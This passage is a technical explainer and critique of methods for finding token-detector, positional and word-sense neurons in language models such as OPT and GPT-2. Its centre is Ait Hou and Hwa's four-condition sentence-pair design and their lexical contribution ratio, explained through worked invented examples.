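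A neuron detects a single token if its sum, u·e + u·c + b, is positive whenever that token appears and never otherwise. Suppose b is −6, the token term u·e is 10 for " bank" and at most 4 for any other token, and the context term u·c varies between −3 and 2. The sum is then between 1 and 6 on " bank" and at most 0 elsewhere, so the neuron fires on every " bank" and on nothing else. If the context term could fall to −5, the neuron would miss some occurrences of " bank".

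A neuron can pass the test and still respond to a word's meaning. The neuron in the first example missed 20 of the 640 occurrences of " bank". If those were the only 20 that referred to the side of a river, the neuron would be detecting the lending sense and would still pass. A token detector can also be polysemantic. A neuron that fires reliably on " bank", " piano" and " seven" would pass, because the rule limits the number of tokens but does not require them to be related.

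The rule also sets no minimum number of occurrences, so a neuron that fired once, on a token that occurred once, would pass. Even if a neuron fires on all 20 occurrences of a token, its true firing rate could be as low as 86 percent, since a neuron with that rate has a 5 percent chance of firing all 20 times. To rule out a rate below 95 percent with the same confidence, the neuron would have to fire on all 59 of 59 occurrences.

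### What the rule finds in OPT

The largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 token detectors. Its 64 layers have 36,864 neurons each, or about 2.36 million in total, so roughly one neuron in 440 is a token detector, or one in 220 if only the lower half of the layers is counted. In some layers of the lower half, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired across 20 million tokens, either because nothing activates them or because they respond to something very rare. Word forms may still have considerable influence on the neurons that aren't token detectors, since the rule excludes any neuron that fires for a word and also for much else.

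Most of the detectors fire on variants of one word that differ in capitalization, a leading space or an ending. One neuron in layer 5 fires on " weather", " Weather", "weather" and "Weather". Another, in layer 10, fires on eight tokens, including " he", " him" and " himself". A detector can have more than five tokens because step 1 counts only those needed to reach 95 percent of the firings, and step 2 can add rarer ones. The layer 10 neuron also shows that a token detector doesn't have to track a spelling, since "he" and "himself" are different words that share something closer to a meaning.

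Different layers mostly detect different tokens. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Larger models generally have more token detectors, and those with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. Its neurons do not fire mainly on a few tokens, and none are permanently silent. It applies normalisation after each part of a layer instead of before it, and this seemingly minor design choice may change what the test finds.

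Voita and colleagues also examined what the detectors add to the residual stream. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the vector for every token in the vocabulary. A positive product means that the neuron makes the token more likely to come next, and a negative product means less likely. The " weather" neuron makes " patterns" and " conditions", which often follow the word, more likely and " weather" itself less likely. Over 80 percent of token detectors make the tokens that trigger them less likely. The team concluded that the model explicitly removes information about the current token while it builds its prediction of the next.

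This pattern may have a second cause. OPT uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so a push against " weather" both erases part of the current token and makes " weather" less likely to come next. The second effect would be useful in itself, because few words occur twice in a row. The products alone do not separate the two effects.

### Adapting the test to GPT-2

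GPT-2 uses a different activation function, GELU, which multiplies the neuron's sum z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard normal variable is below z:

σ(z) = z × Φ(z)

The activation is −0.16 at z = −1 and −0.004 at z = −3, so it is almost never exactly zero. If every non-zero activation counted as firing, nearly every neuron would fire on nearly every token and none would pass.

One solution is to count only activations above a cut-off, but the choice of cut-off can decide the result. The following invented figures describe one neuron, in texts that contain " bank" 640 times and " banks" 350 times:

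| Cut-off | Firings on " bank" | Firings on " banks" | Firings on other tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 350 | 2,010, on many different tokens | Fails: the two words account for 33 percent of firings |
| 1 | 620 | 340 | 40 | Passes |
| 3 | 410 | 85 | 5 | Fails: it fires on 64 percent of " bank" and 24 percent of " banks" |

A cut-off of zero counts weak activations that may not matter, while a high cut-off discards meaningful ones. Activation scales also differ between neurons, so a fraction of each neuron's maximum activation is probably a better cut-off than a fixed number. Either way, it is worth repeating the test at several cut-offs and reporting how many neurons pass at each.

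#### Variance explained

The other solution uses the activations as they are. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give each token position a label y, which is 1 if the position has some property, such as containing the token " bank", and 0 otherwise. If β is the fraction of positions labelled 1, the score is

1 − [(1 − β) × Var(a | y = 0) + β × Var(a | y = 1)] / Var(a)

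The expression in square brackets is the variance within the two groups of positions. The score is 1 if the label completely determines the activation, and 0 if the average activation is the same in both groups. The score equals the square of the correlation between the activation and the label.

For an on-off neuron that rarely fires, the score is close to the share of its firings that fall on the labelled tokens multiplied by the share of labelled tokens on which it fires. The 95 percent rule applies to each of these fractions separately. With " bank" and " banks" as the labelled tokens, the neuron that passed the rule scores 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.93, and the one that fires on only 60 percent of " banks" scores 0.76. Since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90, a pass mark of 0.9 would be roughly as strict as the 95 percent rule for such neurons.

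Unlike the rule, this score falls if the strength of the firings varies. For a neuron that fires only on a rare token, with a mean activation of μ and a standard deviation of s, it is approximately

1 / (1 + (s/μ)²)

A neuron might fire at 8 on " bank" when the word means a lender and at 2 when it means a riverside. If both senses are equally common, the neuron's mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 3, so the score is 0.74. Under the 95 percent rule, this neuron would count the same as one that always fires at 5.

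#### What the test found in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues studied five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for "universal" neurons, which have counterparts in the other copies that activate on the same inputs. Across 100 million tokens, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium met their criterion. They inspected many of these neurons, then classified them with several hundred automatic variance tests, using labels such as whether a token contains a digit.

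The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires approximately if and only if the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers. The team does not state how many there were or what score a neuron needed to qualify. That model has at most 1,253 universal unigram neurons, plus any unigram neurons without a counterpart in the other copies, so these figures do not give a count of token detectors in GPT-2.

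Some universal neurons respond to individual letters. For 18 of the 26 letters, the team found neurons that fire most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The words that activate such a neuron would look unrelated to anyone who compared only their meanings.

Many unigram neurons also have near duplicates in the same model. Several fire on the token "an", but they differ in how they respond to "an" as a separate word, at the start of "anagram", and inside "gigantism". One explanation the team considers is that duplicates share a common token while each also responds to its own set of rarer features. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but also fits another, that averaging several noisy detectors is more accurate than using one. If the duplicates differ in their rare features, a neuron can pass a token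 test and still be polysemantic in the small share of exceptions the test allows.

### Form detectors

Ait Hou and Hwa needed neurons that track a word in GPT-2 whether or not they also fire for other words. For each word, they took sentences that contain it and recorded every neuron's activation at the word's last token. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of those activations, and μ₀ is the neuron's mean for other words, they compute

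consistency = 1 − s/μ

specificity = (μ − μ₀) / pooled standard deviation

and multiply the two. The K neurons with the highest product are the word's form detectors. A neuron with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on "bank", a mean of 0.2 on other words and a pooled standard deviation of 1 gets 0.8 × 4.8 = 3.84. The calculation uses no sense labels, so Ait Hou and Hwa could check separately how many form detectors ignore word sense, which about two thirds of them did.

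Five invented neurons show how this differs from the other tests. Assume that " bank" makes up one token in 10,000, that half of its occurrences refer to lenders and half to riversides, and that " piano" is equally common:

| The neuron fires | 95 percent rule | Variance explained by " bank" | Consistency on " bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 5 on every " bank" | Passes | 1 | 1 |
| at 8 on lenders and at 2 on riversides | Passes | 0.74 | 0.4 |
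| at 5 on lenders only | Fails | 0.5 | 0 |
| at 5 on every " bank" and every " piano" | Passes | 0.5 | 1 |
| at 6 on every " bank" and at 3 on a tenth of all other tokens | Fails | 0.004 | 1 |

The neuron in the last row shows the largest disagreement. Only about one in 1,000 of its firings is on " bank", so it is far from being a token detector. But its consistency is perfect and its specificity is above 6, so it could easily rank among the form detectors for "bank". Specificity compares average activations, so the word's rarity does not affect it. Ranking neurons this way is therefore suitable for finding those that contribute to the overlap between two sentences with the same word, which is what Ait Hou and Hwa want to explain, but it does not show that the word is the main thing those neurons respond to.

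The lenders-only neuron gets a consistency of 0 because its activations vary so much between sentences. When the sentences contain both senses in similar numbers, as Ait Hou and Hwa's do, neurons that separate the senses get lower scores, even though the score uses no labels. Form detectors therefore tend to respond similarly to different senses of a word partly because of how they are defined.

The method also ranks neurons by score without setting a minimum, so every word gets K form detectors even if no neuron tracks it well. For one analysis, Ait Hou and Hwa set K to 50, which is 1.6 percent of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer. Since their dataset has 407 words, the average neuron in a layer is a form detector for between six and seven words. Many form detectors must therefore respond to several words, which need not be related.

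Implementing the score in GPT-2 also requires handling activations near or below zero. If μ is close to zero, s/μ can be very large. If consistency and specificity are both negative, their product is positive, so a neuron that responds erratically to the word, and less strongly than to other words, could rank highly. Restricting the ranking to neurons with a clearly positive mean on the word would avoid both problems.

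### Neurons for sequences of tokens

Some neurons fire on a sequence of tokens, called an n-gram. A neuron that fires on " security" only after " social" is silent on most uses of " security", so it fails step 2 of the 95 percent rule. It can pass if the rule is applied to pairs of tokens instead. When Voita and colleagues counted pairs and triples, they again found more specialised neurons in larger OPT models, and the gap between large and small models was wider than for single tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that Chang and Bergen also identified circuits for pairs of tokens in the Pythia models.

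An n-gram neuron can be polysemantic in a way that shared words do not explain. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word terms, such as "prime factors". For each term, the team collected 2,000 short passages ending with it and 8,000 ending with a pair that contained only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, so each appeared to detect one term. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams.

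One of them is the neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest firings were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would probably mistake it for a detector of a German word fragment.

This neuron depends on specific tokens, but "prime factors" and "International Coven" share neither a word nor a meaning. It is polysemantic whether we define features as words or as meanings, so a correction for shared words should leave its score unchanged. A neuron driven by tokens counts as monosemantic only if those tokens are variants of one word.

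The model can still identify a term from several such neurons. The team found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" but otherwise respond to different things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. N-grams suit this sharing because only one pair of tokens can end at any position, so two of these features are never present at once. In the example of two features stored in one number, errors occurred only when both were present.

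### Neurons that depend on position or context

Some neurons respond mainly to where a token is in the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues computed how often each neuron fires at each of T = 2,048 positions. If f is a neuron's overall firing rate and fₚ its rate at position p, the mutual information between firing and position is

I = (1/T) × Σ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))], summed over p

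They call a neuron positional if I is above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second has an I of 0.69. Firing rates of 70 percent in the first half and 30 percent in the second give 0.08, which is above the cut-off, while rates of 60 and 40 percent give 0.02, which is below it. The cut-off excludes neurons that fire at fewer than about 1 percent of positions, even if position fully determines when they fire, because the entropy of firing is an upper limit on I.

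In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten positional neurons fire in regular bands that together cover every position. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2 and found positional neurons mostly in the first three layers. The texts that activate such a neuron have no words or subject in common, so the scores based on ratings, explanations or clusters would tend to make it look highly polysemantic, even though it responds to one simple property, position. It is worth testing for position before treating a neuron with unrelated top examples as polysemantic.

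The previous token can also determine a neuron's activation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a neuron that fires if the previous token contains a comma. They then repeated their unigram tests with every label shifted one position later and found many more such neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. Without that shift, such a neuron appears to fire on an arbitrary set of words.

A context neuron's activation on a token depends on the surrounding text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes one in layer 6 of a Pythia model that fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go, although many other programming languages use the same word. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a grammatical example, a neuron that fires on words such as "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. A list of its most activating tokens could make it look like a detector for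 a few conjunctions. Comparing its activations on the same token in the middle of a clause and at clause boundaries would show that it also depends on context.

At the other extreme, a neuron can depend entirely on the current token without detecting any particular one. The first MLP layer in the Pythia models receives no information from other positions, so each of its neurons has exactly the same activation on every " bank", but may still fire on thousands of different tokens. The variance test can measure this dependence if each token in the vocabulary gets its own group, instead of the two groups used for a yes-or-no label. The variance between groups would be 100 percent of the total for every neuron in that layer and much lower for the Go neuron. The test should leave out tokens that occur only once, because their groups have no internal variance and raise the result.

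### Newer models

There seems to be no comparable count of token detectors for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether they have as many as OPT. Arora and colleagues do list individual neurons whose descriptions name a single token, such as one for "Answer" in layer 0 and one for "to" in layer 12. The description for "to" also includes a condition on the preceding text, which suggests that this neuron would fail the 95 percent rule. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that over 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, but this figure covers all types of universal neuron, not just token detectors.

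*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) describes "rare token neurons", which have an unusually strong influence on how well a model predicts rare tokens. These are not token detectors, because their definition does not depend on what makes them fire.

To count token detectors in many newer models, the test would also have to be run separately on positive and negative activations. Models such as LLaMA 2 use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron could respond to one word with a positive activation and to another with a negative one, and a test of positive activations alone would miss the second word.

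## Separating word form from meaning with four kinds of sentence pair

A neuron that tracks the word "bank" and a neuron that mixes two unrelated concepts both add to the overlap between a sentence about a bank loan and one about a river bank. To measure how much of the overlap comes from the word, researchers have to vary the word and its meaning separately. Ait Hou and Hwa did this in April 2026 with four kinds of sentence pair. Earlier studies had made some of the same comparisons on hidden states, the vectors a model passes from layer to layer (in GPT-2, the residual stream).

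### Word identity in hidden states

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how similar a word's hidden states are across different sentences. In GPT-2, even two random words have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and almost 1 in the last layer, so Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity of random words. The adjusted similarity was positive but fell with depth in all three models tested. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most between sentences, although they hardly have several meanings, so much of the variation is unrelated to word sense. Ethayarajh used no sense labels, so the results do not show that hidden states cluster by word before they cluster by sense, although Ait Hou and Hwa cite the study as evidence for this.

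*Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues, 2021) did use sense labels. The researchers clustered the hidden states of words in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and compared the clusters with each word's spelling (singular or plural, for example) and its sense as judged by people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the English clusters scored 0.91 for spelling and 0.02 for sense in layer 1, and 0.39 and 0.12 in layer 12.

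A word's hidden states do differ by sense, however. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025; cited as Lyu by Ait Hou and Hwa) tested 100 English homonyms with ten sentences per sense. They measured how many degrees closer a word's hidden states are when two sentences use the same sense than when they use different senses. At the best layer, the difference was 9.6 degrees in GPT-2 small, 16.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 25.3 in DeBERTa v3 large, a far smaller model than Llama that reads in both directions.

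These studies compare uses of the same word with each other or with random words. None includes pairs of different words that share a meaning, so they cannot show whether a shared word or a shared meaning produces more overlap.

### The four conditions

The design of Ait Hou and Hwa crosses the two factors. The example sentences are invented, and the abbreviations are the ones used in their paper:

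| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | SL: "The bank approved the loan" and "She owes the bank money" | PS: "The bank approved the loan" and "They fished from the bank" |
| Different word | SYN: "The bank approved the loan" and "She owes the lender money" | CL: "The bank approved the loan" and "He tuned the piano" |

SL pairs should give the most overlap and CL pairs the least. The informative comparison is between PS pairs, which share only the word, and SYN pairs, which share only the meaning.

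"SL" stands for "same lemma", meaning the same dictionary headword. "Bank" and "banks" therefore appear to count as the same word, although they are different tokens and, as Laicher and colleagues found, can have quite different hidden states. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on words that can be nouns or verbs, which treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items to avoid this problem. Mixing the forms lowers the overlap in both same-word conditions, so it probably understates the effect of sharing an exact token. It can also exaggerate the effect of meaning if one sense occurs mostly in one form, as with "arms" meaning weapons, which is nearly always plural. A repeat of the experiment should match the forms within each pair.

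### Sentences and synonyms

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s American texts in which annotators marked each content word with its sense in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs with two senses each and at least five sentences per sense (ten on average). They excluded verbs such as "have" and "get", whose senses often differ only in grammar. About 62 percent of the remaining words are verbs.

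They also required the two senses to be far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, with a score below 0.50 on a standard measure called Wu-Palmer similarity. They report that moving this limit between 0.35 and 0.65 does not change the order of the four conditions. But every sense pair in the dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.22, so lowering the limit to 0.35 removes no pairs and does not test the result. A low score is also weaker evidence that two senses are unrelated when the word is a verb, because WordNet arranges verbs in many shallow, separate trees and can put related senses in different ones. If some of the PS pairs have related meanings, part of their overlap comes from meaning, and the analysis wrongly attributes it to word form.

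The SYN condition requires words with a WordNet synonym that occurs in at least three SemCor sentences. Only 251 of the 407 words have such a synonym for either sense, so there are about 12,500 SYN pairs, compared with about 40,700 for each of the other conditions.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards word form, because the sentences in a PS pair contain exactly the same word, while synonyms share a meaning only roughly. A lender need not be a bank, for example, and people use the two words in different contexts. Finding more overlap in PS than in SYN therefore shows only that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning as closely as WordNet synonyms do, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Ait Hou and Hwa draw.

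### Where and how to measure overlap

Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of all MLP neurons at the last token of the target word. If the tokenizer splits the word, the early layers may not yet represent it as a whole. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested this by splitting words that are normally a single token. From layer 8 on, the last piece's hidden state usually matched the whole word, and the match rate peaked above 80 percent in layer 15. GPT-2 also can't use clues to the target word's meaning that come later in the sentence, but the annotators could. This makes the effect of meaning look smaller.

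With the activations in the two sentences as vectors a and b, the three measures of overlap are:

- Cosine similarity, (a·b)/(|a||b|).
- Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. A neuron counts as active if the absolute value of its activation is above the median for that sentence.
- Magnitude divergence, the average of |aᵢ − bᵢ| over the neurons active in both sentences. Lower values mean more similar activations.

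The median rule counts half of the neurons as active in every sentence. Two random halves of a layer share a quarter of its neurons and together cover three quarters, so the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is 1/3. The rule also counts some neurons with small negative activations as active.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness in that a few neurons with very large activations can dominate it. Timkey and van Schijndel reported such dimensions in hidden states in 2021, so Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation before their analysis. The same step would be a useful check on neuron activations. All three measures still rank SL as the most similar condition, followed by PS, SYN and CL.

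### From four averages to one ratio

The lexical contribution ratio, R_lex, summarises the four averages:

R_lex = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

Its meaning is clearest if form and meaning contribute independently. Suppose any two sentences have a base overlap B, a shared word adds L, and a shared meaning adds S. Then

SL = B + L + S

PS = B + L

SYN = B + S

CL = B

and substituting these gives

R_lex = (L − S) / (L + S)

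The ratio R_lex is 1 if only word form matters, 0 if form and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only meaning matters. Form's share of the added overlap is L/(L + S) = (1 + R_lex)/2. In layer 6 of GPT-2, R_lex is 0.423, so form accounts for about 71 percent and meaning for 29 percent. The base overlap B cancels out, so the high similarity between random words, which Ethayarajh had to subtract, does not affect the ratio.

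LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model tested, has an average cosine similarity of 0.117 for PS and 0.076 for SYN, and an R_lex of 0.45. The difference between the two similarities, 0.041, is L − S, and dividing it by R_lex gives 0.091 for L + S. L is therefore about 0.066 and S about 0.025, so form's share of the sum is 73 percent. These figures imply that SL is only about 0.14. Two sentences that use the same word in the same sense therefore produce quite different activations in this model, and neither form nor meaning explains most of a layer's activation at that word.

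### Results in nine models

PS was above SYN in all nine models, which range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and the 95 percent confidence interval for R_lex stayed above zero in every layer. Six of the models show how the ratio changes with depth:

| Model | R_lex of token embeddings | R_lex in layer 0 | Lowest R_lex in any layer | Form's share at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 (layer 11) | 65% |
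| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 (layer 23) | 64% |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 (layer 11) | 60% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 (layer 6) | 63% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 (layer 35) | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 (layer 38) | 63% |

BERT and ELECTRA process text in both directions, so they can use context on either side of the word. This may be why their values start lower, although the lowest values are similar in all six models.

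A falling ratio can mean that the effect of form shrinks, the effect of meaning grows, or both. There is some evidence for each change. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers to identify a word's base form from hidden states in 25 models. For English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1 and declined with depth, which suggests that word identity becomes harder to recover. Ma and colleagues found that the separation between senses grows over the early layers.

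The ratio declines unevenly. In GPT-2 it falls to 0.418 in layer 7, rises to 0.462 in layer 9 and then drops to 0.290 in layer 11. In LLaMA-2-13B it falls to 0.262 by layer 10, a quarter of the way through, then rises back to 0.476 in layer 20 before falling again. In the newer Llama 3 models, Ma and colleagues found that the senses were furthest apart about a fifth of the way through, then moved closer together, with a smaller peak in separation later. Their models and measure were different, but the two results are consistent, since the ratio should be low where the senses are well separated.

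Cosine similarity may underestimate the role of meaning in late layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares GPT-2's hidden states for two senses of a word. The average cosine distance was 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones. Over the same layers, the divergence between the next-token predictions for the two senses rose from 2.1 to 10.7 and then 16.5. The hidden states were therefore closer by cosine in the late layers than in the middle ones, even though the predictions differed more. R_lex is a ratio of cosine differences, so it does not measure how much the remaining differences affect the model's output.

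#### Wikipedia text

To rule out an effect of SemCor's age, Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, using GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. PS was again significantly higher than SYN in every layer. In a few late layers, SYN and CL were about equal, so sharing a meaning without sharing a word added almost nothing.

On Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 in layer 0 to 0.57 in layer 11. Ait Hou and Hwa describe this as a close match to SemCor, where it fell from 0.74 to 0.29, but the Wikipedia values are much higher. Form's share in the last layer is 79 percent on Wikipedia and 65 percent on SemCor, which leaves about 21 and 35 percent for meaning. The difference may arise because the Wikipedia test has no verbs, far fewer words and possibly looser synonyms. A figure such as 71 percent therefore describes one model layer on one set of words and synonyms, and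 should not serve as a general estimate of how much of the overlap in GPT-2 comes from word form.

### Testing the assumptions

#### Do the effects add?

Converting R_lex into a share assumes that a shared word adds the same amount of overlap whether or not the meaning is also shared. The interaction term measures departures from this:

I = SL − PS − SYN + CL

It is zero if the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa report values between −0.04 and 0.04 in all models and conclude that the effects are additive.

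This range is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but not compared with the effects in LLaMA-2-70B, where PS and SYN differ by only 0.041. If the interaction term I were 0.04 in that model, L + S would be 0.051 instead of 0.091, and form's share would be 90 percent. If it were −0.04, form's share would be 66 percent. The actual value of I for this model may be much closer to zero. PS is above SYN whatever the value of I, because the interaction term only affects SL.

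Houghton and colleagues give a reason to expect some interaction in deeper layers. They split hidden states into a part for the word (such as "walk"), a part for its class (noun or verb), and a part specific to the combination ("walk" as a verb). In six models, the combination's part was below 1 percent of the total in layer 0, but between 10 and 25 percent in the deepest layer. If word senses behave like word classes, the conversion is less reliable in deeper layers. The team also often found a slight interaction in small ReLU networks trained on an artificial language that had none, so the activation function can create an interaction that is absent from the language.

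#### Does the choice of synonyms matter?

Since 156 words lack a synonym, Ait Hou and Hwa also computed a ratio that does not need SYN:

(PS − CL) / (SL − CL)

The new ratio's curve over the layers resembled that of R_lex, and they conclude that the findings do not depend on which words have synonyms. But the two ratios measure different things. If the effects add, the new ratio equals L/(L + S), which is form's share. In layer 6 of GPT-2, where R_lex is 0.42, the new ratio should therefore be about 0.71. Comparing the shapes of the curves does not directly test whether the effects add, but checking whether the new ratio equals (1 + R_lex)/2 in each layer would.

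This version is also biased, because the two sentences in a PS pair use the target word as the same part of speech, whereas a CL pair may combine a noun with a verb. Any overlap from a shared part of speech therefore counts as an effect of the word.

Another check compared SL − PS between words with synonyms and words without. No test in any model found a significant difference (lowest p = 0.13). SL and PS pairs both share the word and differ only in meaning, so SL − PS estimates S, the effect of meaning. The check therefore suggests that S is similar in both groups, but it doesn't test whether L is. PS − CL would estimate L, and the data for it exist for all 407 words.

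The same confusion affects a comparison of nouns and verbs. SL − PS is larger for nouns, which Ait Hou and Hwa interpret as a stronger effect of word identity. Under their own model, a larger difference means a stronger effect of *meaning*. The difference between nouns and verbs also matters for the synonym check, because 69 percent of the words with synonyms are verbs, compared with 50 percent of those without.

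#### Frequency and position

R_lex has a correlation of only 0.15 with word frequency, so frequency accounts for about 2 percent of its variance. Its correlation with the word's position is not significant.

To examine position in more detail, Scott and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to compare homonym pairs with pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", in which "cat" changes position and grammatical role but keeps its meaning. In the middle layers, the median cosine distance was 0.55 for the homonyms and 0.22 for the reordered sentences, so position and role alone produce a sizeable difference. The four-condition design accounts for this effect better than comparing only two senses, because the SL pairs also differ in position and context.

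### The embedding baseline

Two sentences with "bank" might overlap simply because both start from the same token embedding. To test this, Ait Hou and Hwa computed R_lex on the embeddings themselves. In GPT-2 the result was 0.713, slightly below the 0.735 at layer 0. R_lex was also higher at layer 0 than in the embeddings for the five other left-to-right models they tested this way, but not for BERT or ELECTRA. They conclude that the left-to-right models amplify the effect of word form already present in the embeddings.

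For GPT-2, this holds only in layer 0. The ratio is below the baseline in layer 1, at 0.629, and stays below it in all later layers. GPT-2 Medium shows the same pattern, with a baseline of 0.720 and a ratio of 0.700 in layer 1. The results fit a simpler account, in which the model starts with a strong word signal from the embedding and dilutes it as it adds context.

Even the small excess in layer 0 need not be something the model has learned. As *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) points out, a word's representations are equal across contexts right after the embedding layer. Leaving inflected forms aside, SL and PS are therefore both 1 for the embeddings. If CL is 0, SYN must be 0.287 to give a ratio of 0.713. Now suppose these vectors pass through a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. Two inputs at an angle θ then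 produce activations with a cosine similarity of

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

This leaves 1 unchanged but turns 0.287 into 0.475 and 0 into 0.318. The new ratio is (1 − 0.475)/(1 − 0.318) = 0.77, so an untrained layer can raise the ratio by more than layer 0 of GPT-2 does. The calculation is only a rough guide, because GPT-2's activation function is GELU and its first attention layer has already added some context. A better baseline would come from passing the embeddings through the model's own first MLP layer with no context added.

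The embeddings also violate additivity. SL − PS is 0 because the embeddings contain no information about context, but SYN − CL is 0.287 because synonyms have similar embeddings. The baseline of 0.713 therefore can't be used to calculate the share due to word form.

Ait Hou and Hwa mainly argue that a neuron for a word form should not count as a mixture of two concepts. This argument holds whether the model amplifies the word signal or only inherits it. The baseline matters for the separate question of whether training has given the model extra machinery for representing word forms.

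### Overlap across a layer is not a count of concepts

R_lex compares whole layers, but polysemanticity is a property of single neurons, so the layer 6 result can't show that 71 percent of GPT-2's apparent polysemanticity comes from shared words.

A hypothetical layer of four neurons shows the problem. The neurons respond to the word "bank", the word "lender", the subject of lending and the subject of rivers. The word neurons fire at 8 and the subject neurons at 6, so the activations are (8, 0, 6, 0) for "bank" in its lending sense, (8, 0, 0, 6) for "bank" in its river sense and (0, 8, 6, 0) for "lender". The cosine similarities are 1 for SL, 0.64 for PS, 0.36 for SYN and 0 for CL, so R_lex is 0.28 even though every neuron is monosemantic.

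Now rotate the axes of the "bank" neuron and the lending neuron by 45 degrees. One of the new neurons has the sum of the two old activations divided by √2, and the other has their difference divided by √2:

| Input | "Bank" neuron | Lending neuron | First new neuron | Second new neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", lending sense | 8 | 6 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| "bank", river sense | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
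| "lender" | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | −4.2 |

The first new neuron fires for both the riverside and the word "lender", which share neither a form nor a meaning, so it is polysemantic whether features are words or meanings. But a rotation preserves every angle between vectors, so all four cosine similarities are unchanged and R_lex is still 0.28. Two layers can therefore have the same R_lex even if all the neurons in one are monosemantic and some in the other are not. (GPT-2's neurons cannot reach −4.2, but those of LLaMA 2 can.)

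Jaccard overlap and magnitude divergence compare activations neuron by neuron, so a rotation can change them. But both measures combine the results over the whole layer, so they also don't show what individual neurons respond to. To find out whether a neuron distinguishes a lender from a riverside, a researcher has to compare that neuron's activations on the two senses of "bank".

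## Testing whether a single neuron distinguishes word senses

A researcher can test whether a neuron distinguishes the two senses of "bank" by recording its activation at that word in sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides, then comparing the two sets of activations. Ait Hou and Hwa ran this kind of test on the MLP neurons in GPT-2 and concluded that most neurons that respond to a particular word do not distinguish its senses. But they had only 5 to 15 sentences per sense, so each neuron's result depends heavily on chance.

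### The Sense Selectivity Index

For a word with senses A and B, let μ be a neuron's mean activation for a sense, s its standard deviation and n the number of sentences. The Sense Selectivity Index (SSI) is

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s_pooled

s_pooled = √[((n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²) / (n_A + n_B − 2)]

The SSI is the absolute value of Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. A neuron is sense-selective if its SSI is over 2. It is sense-blind if its SSI is under 0.5 and its activation is above the median, a condition meant to exclude neurons that hardly respond. Both labels apply to one word at a time, so a neuron can be selective for "bank" and blind for "match".

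Here are the activations of an invented neuron in ten sentences per sense:

| Sense of "bank" | Activations | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 1.15 |
| Riverside | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4.6 | 1.17 |

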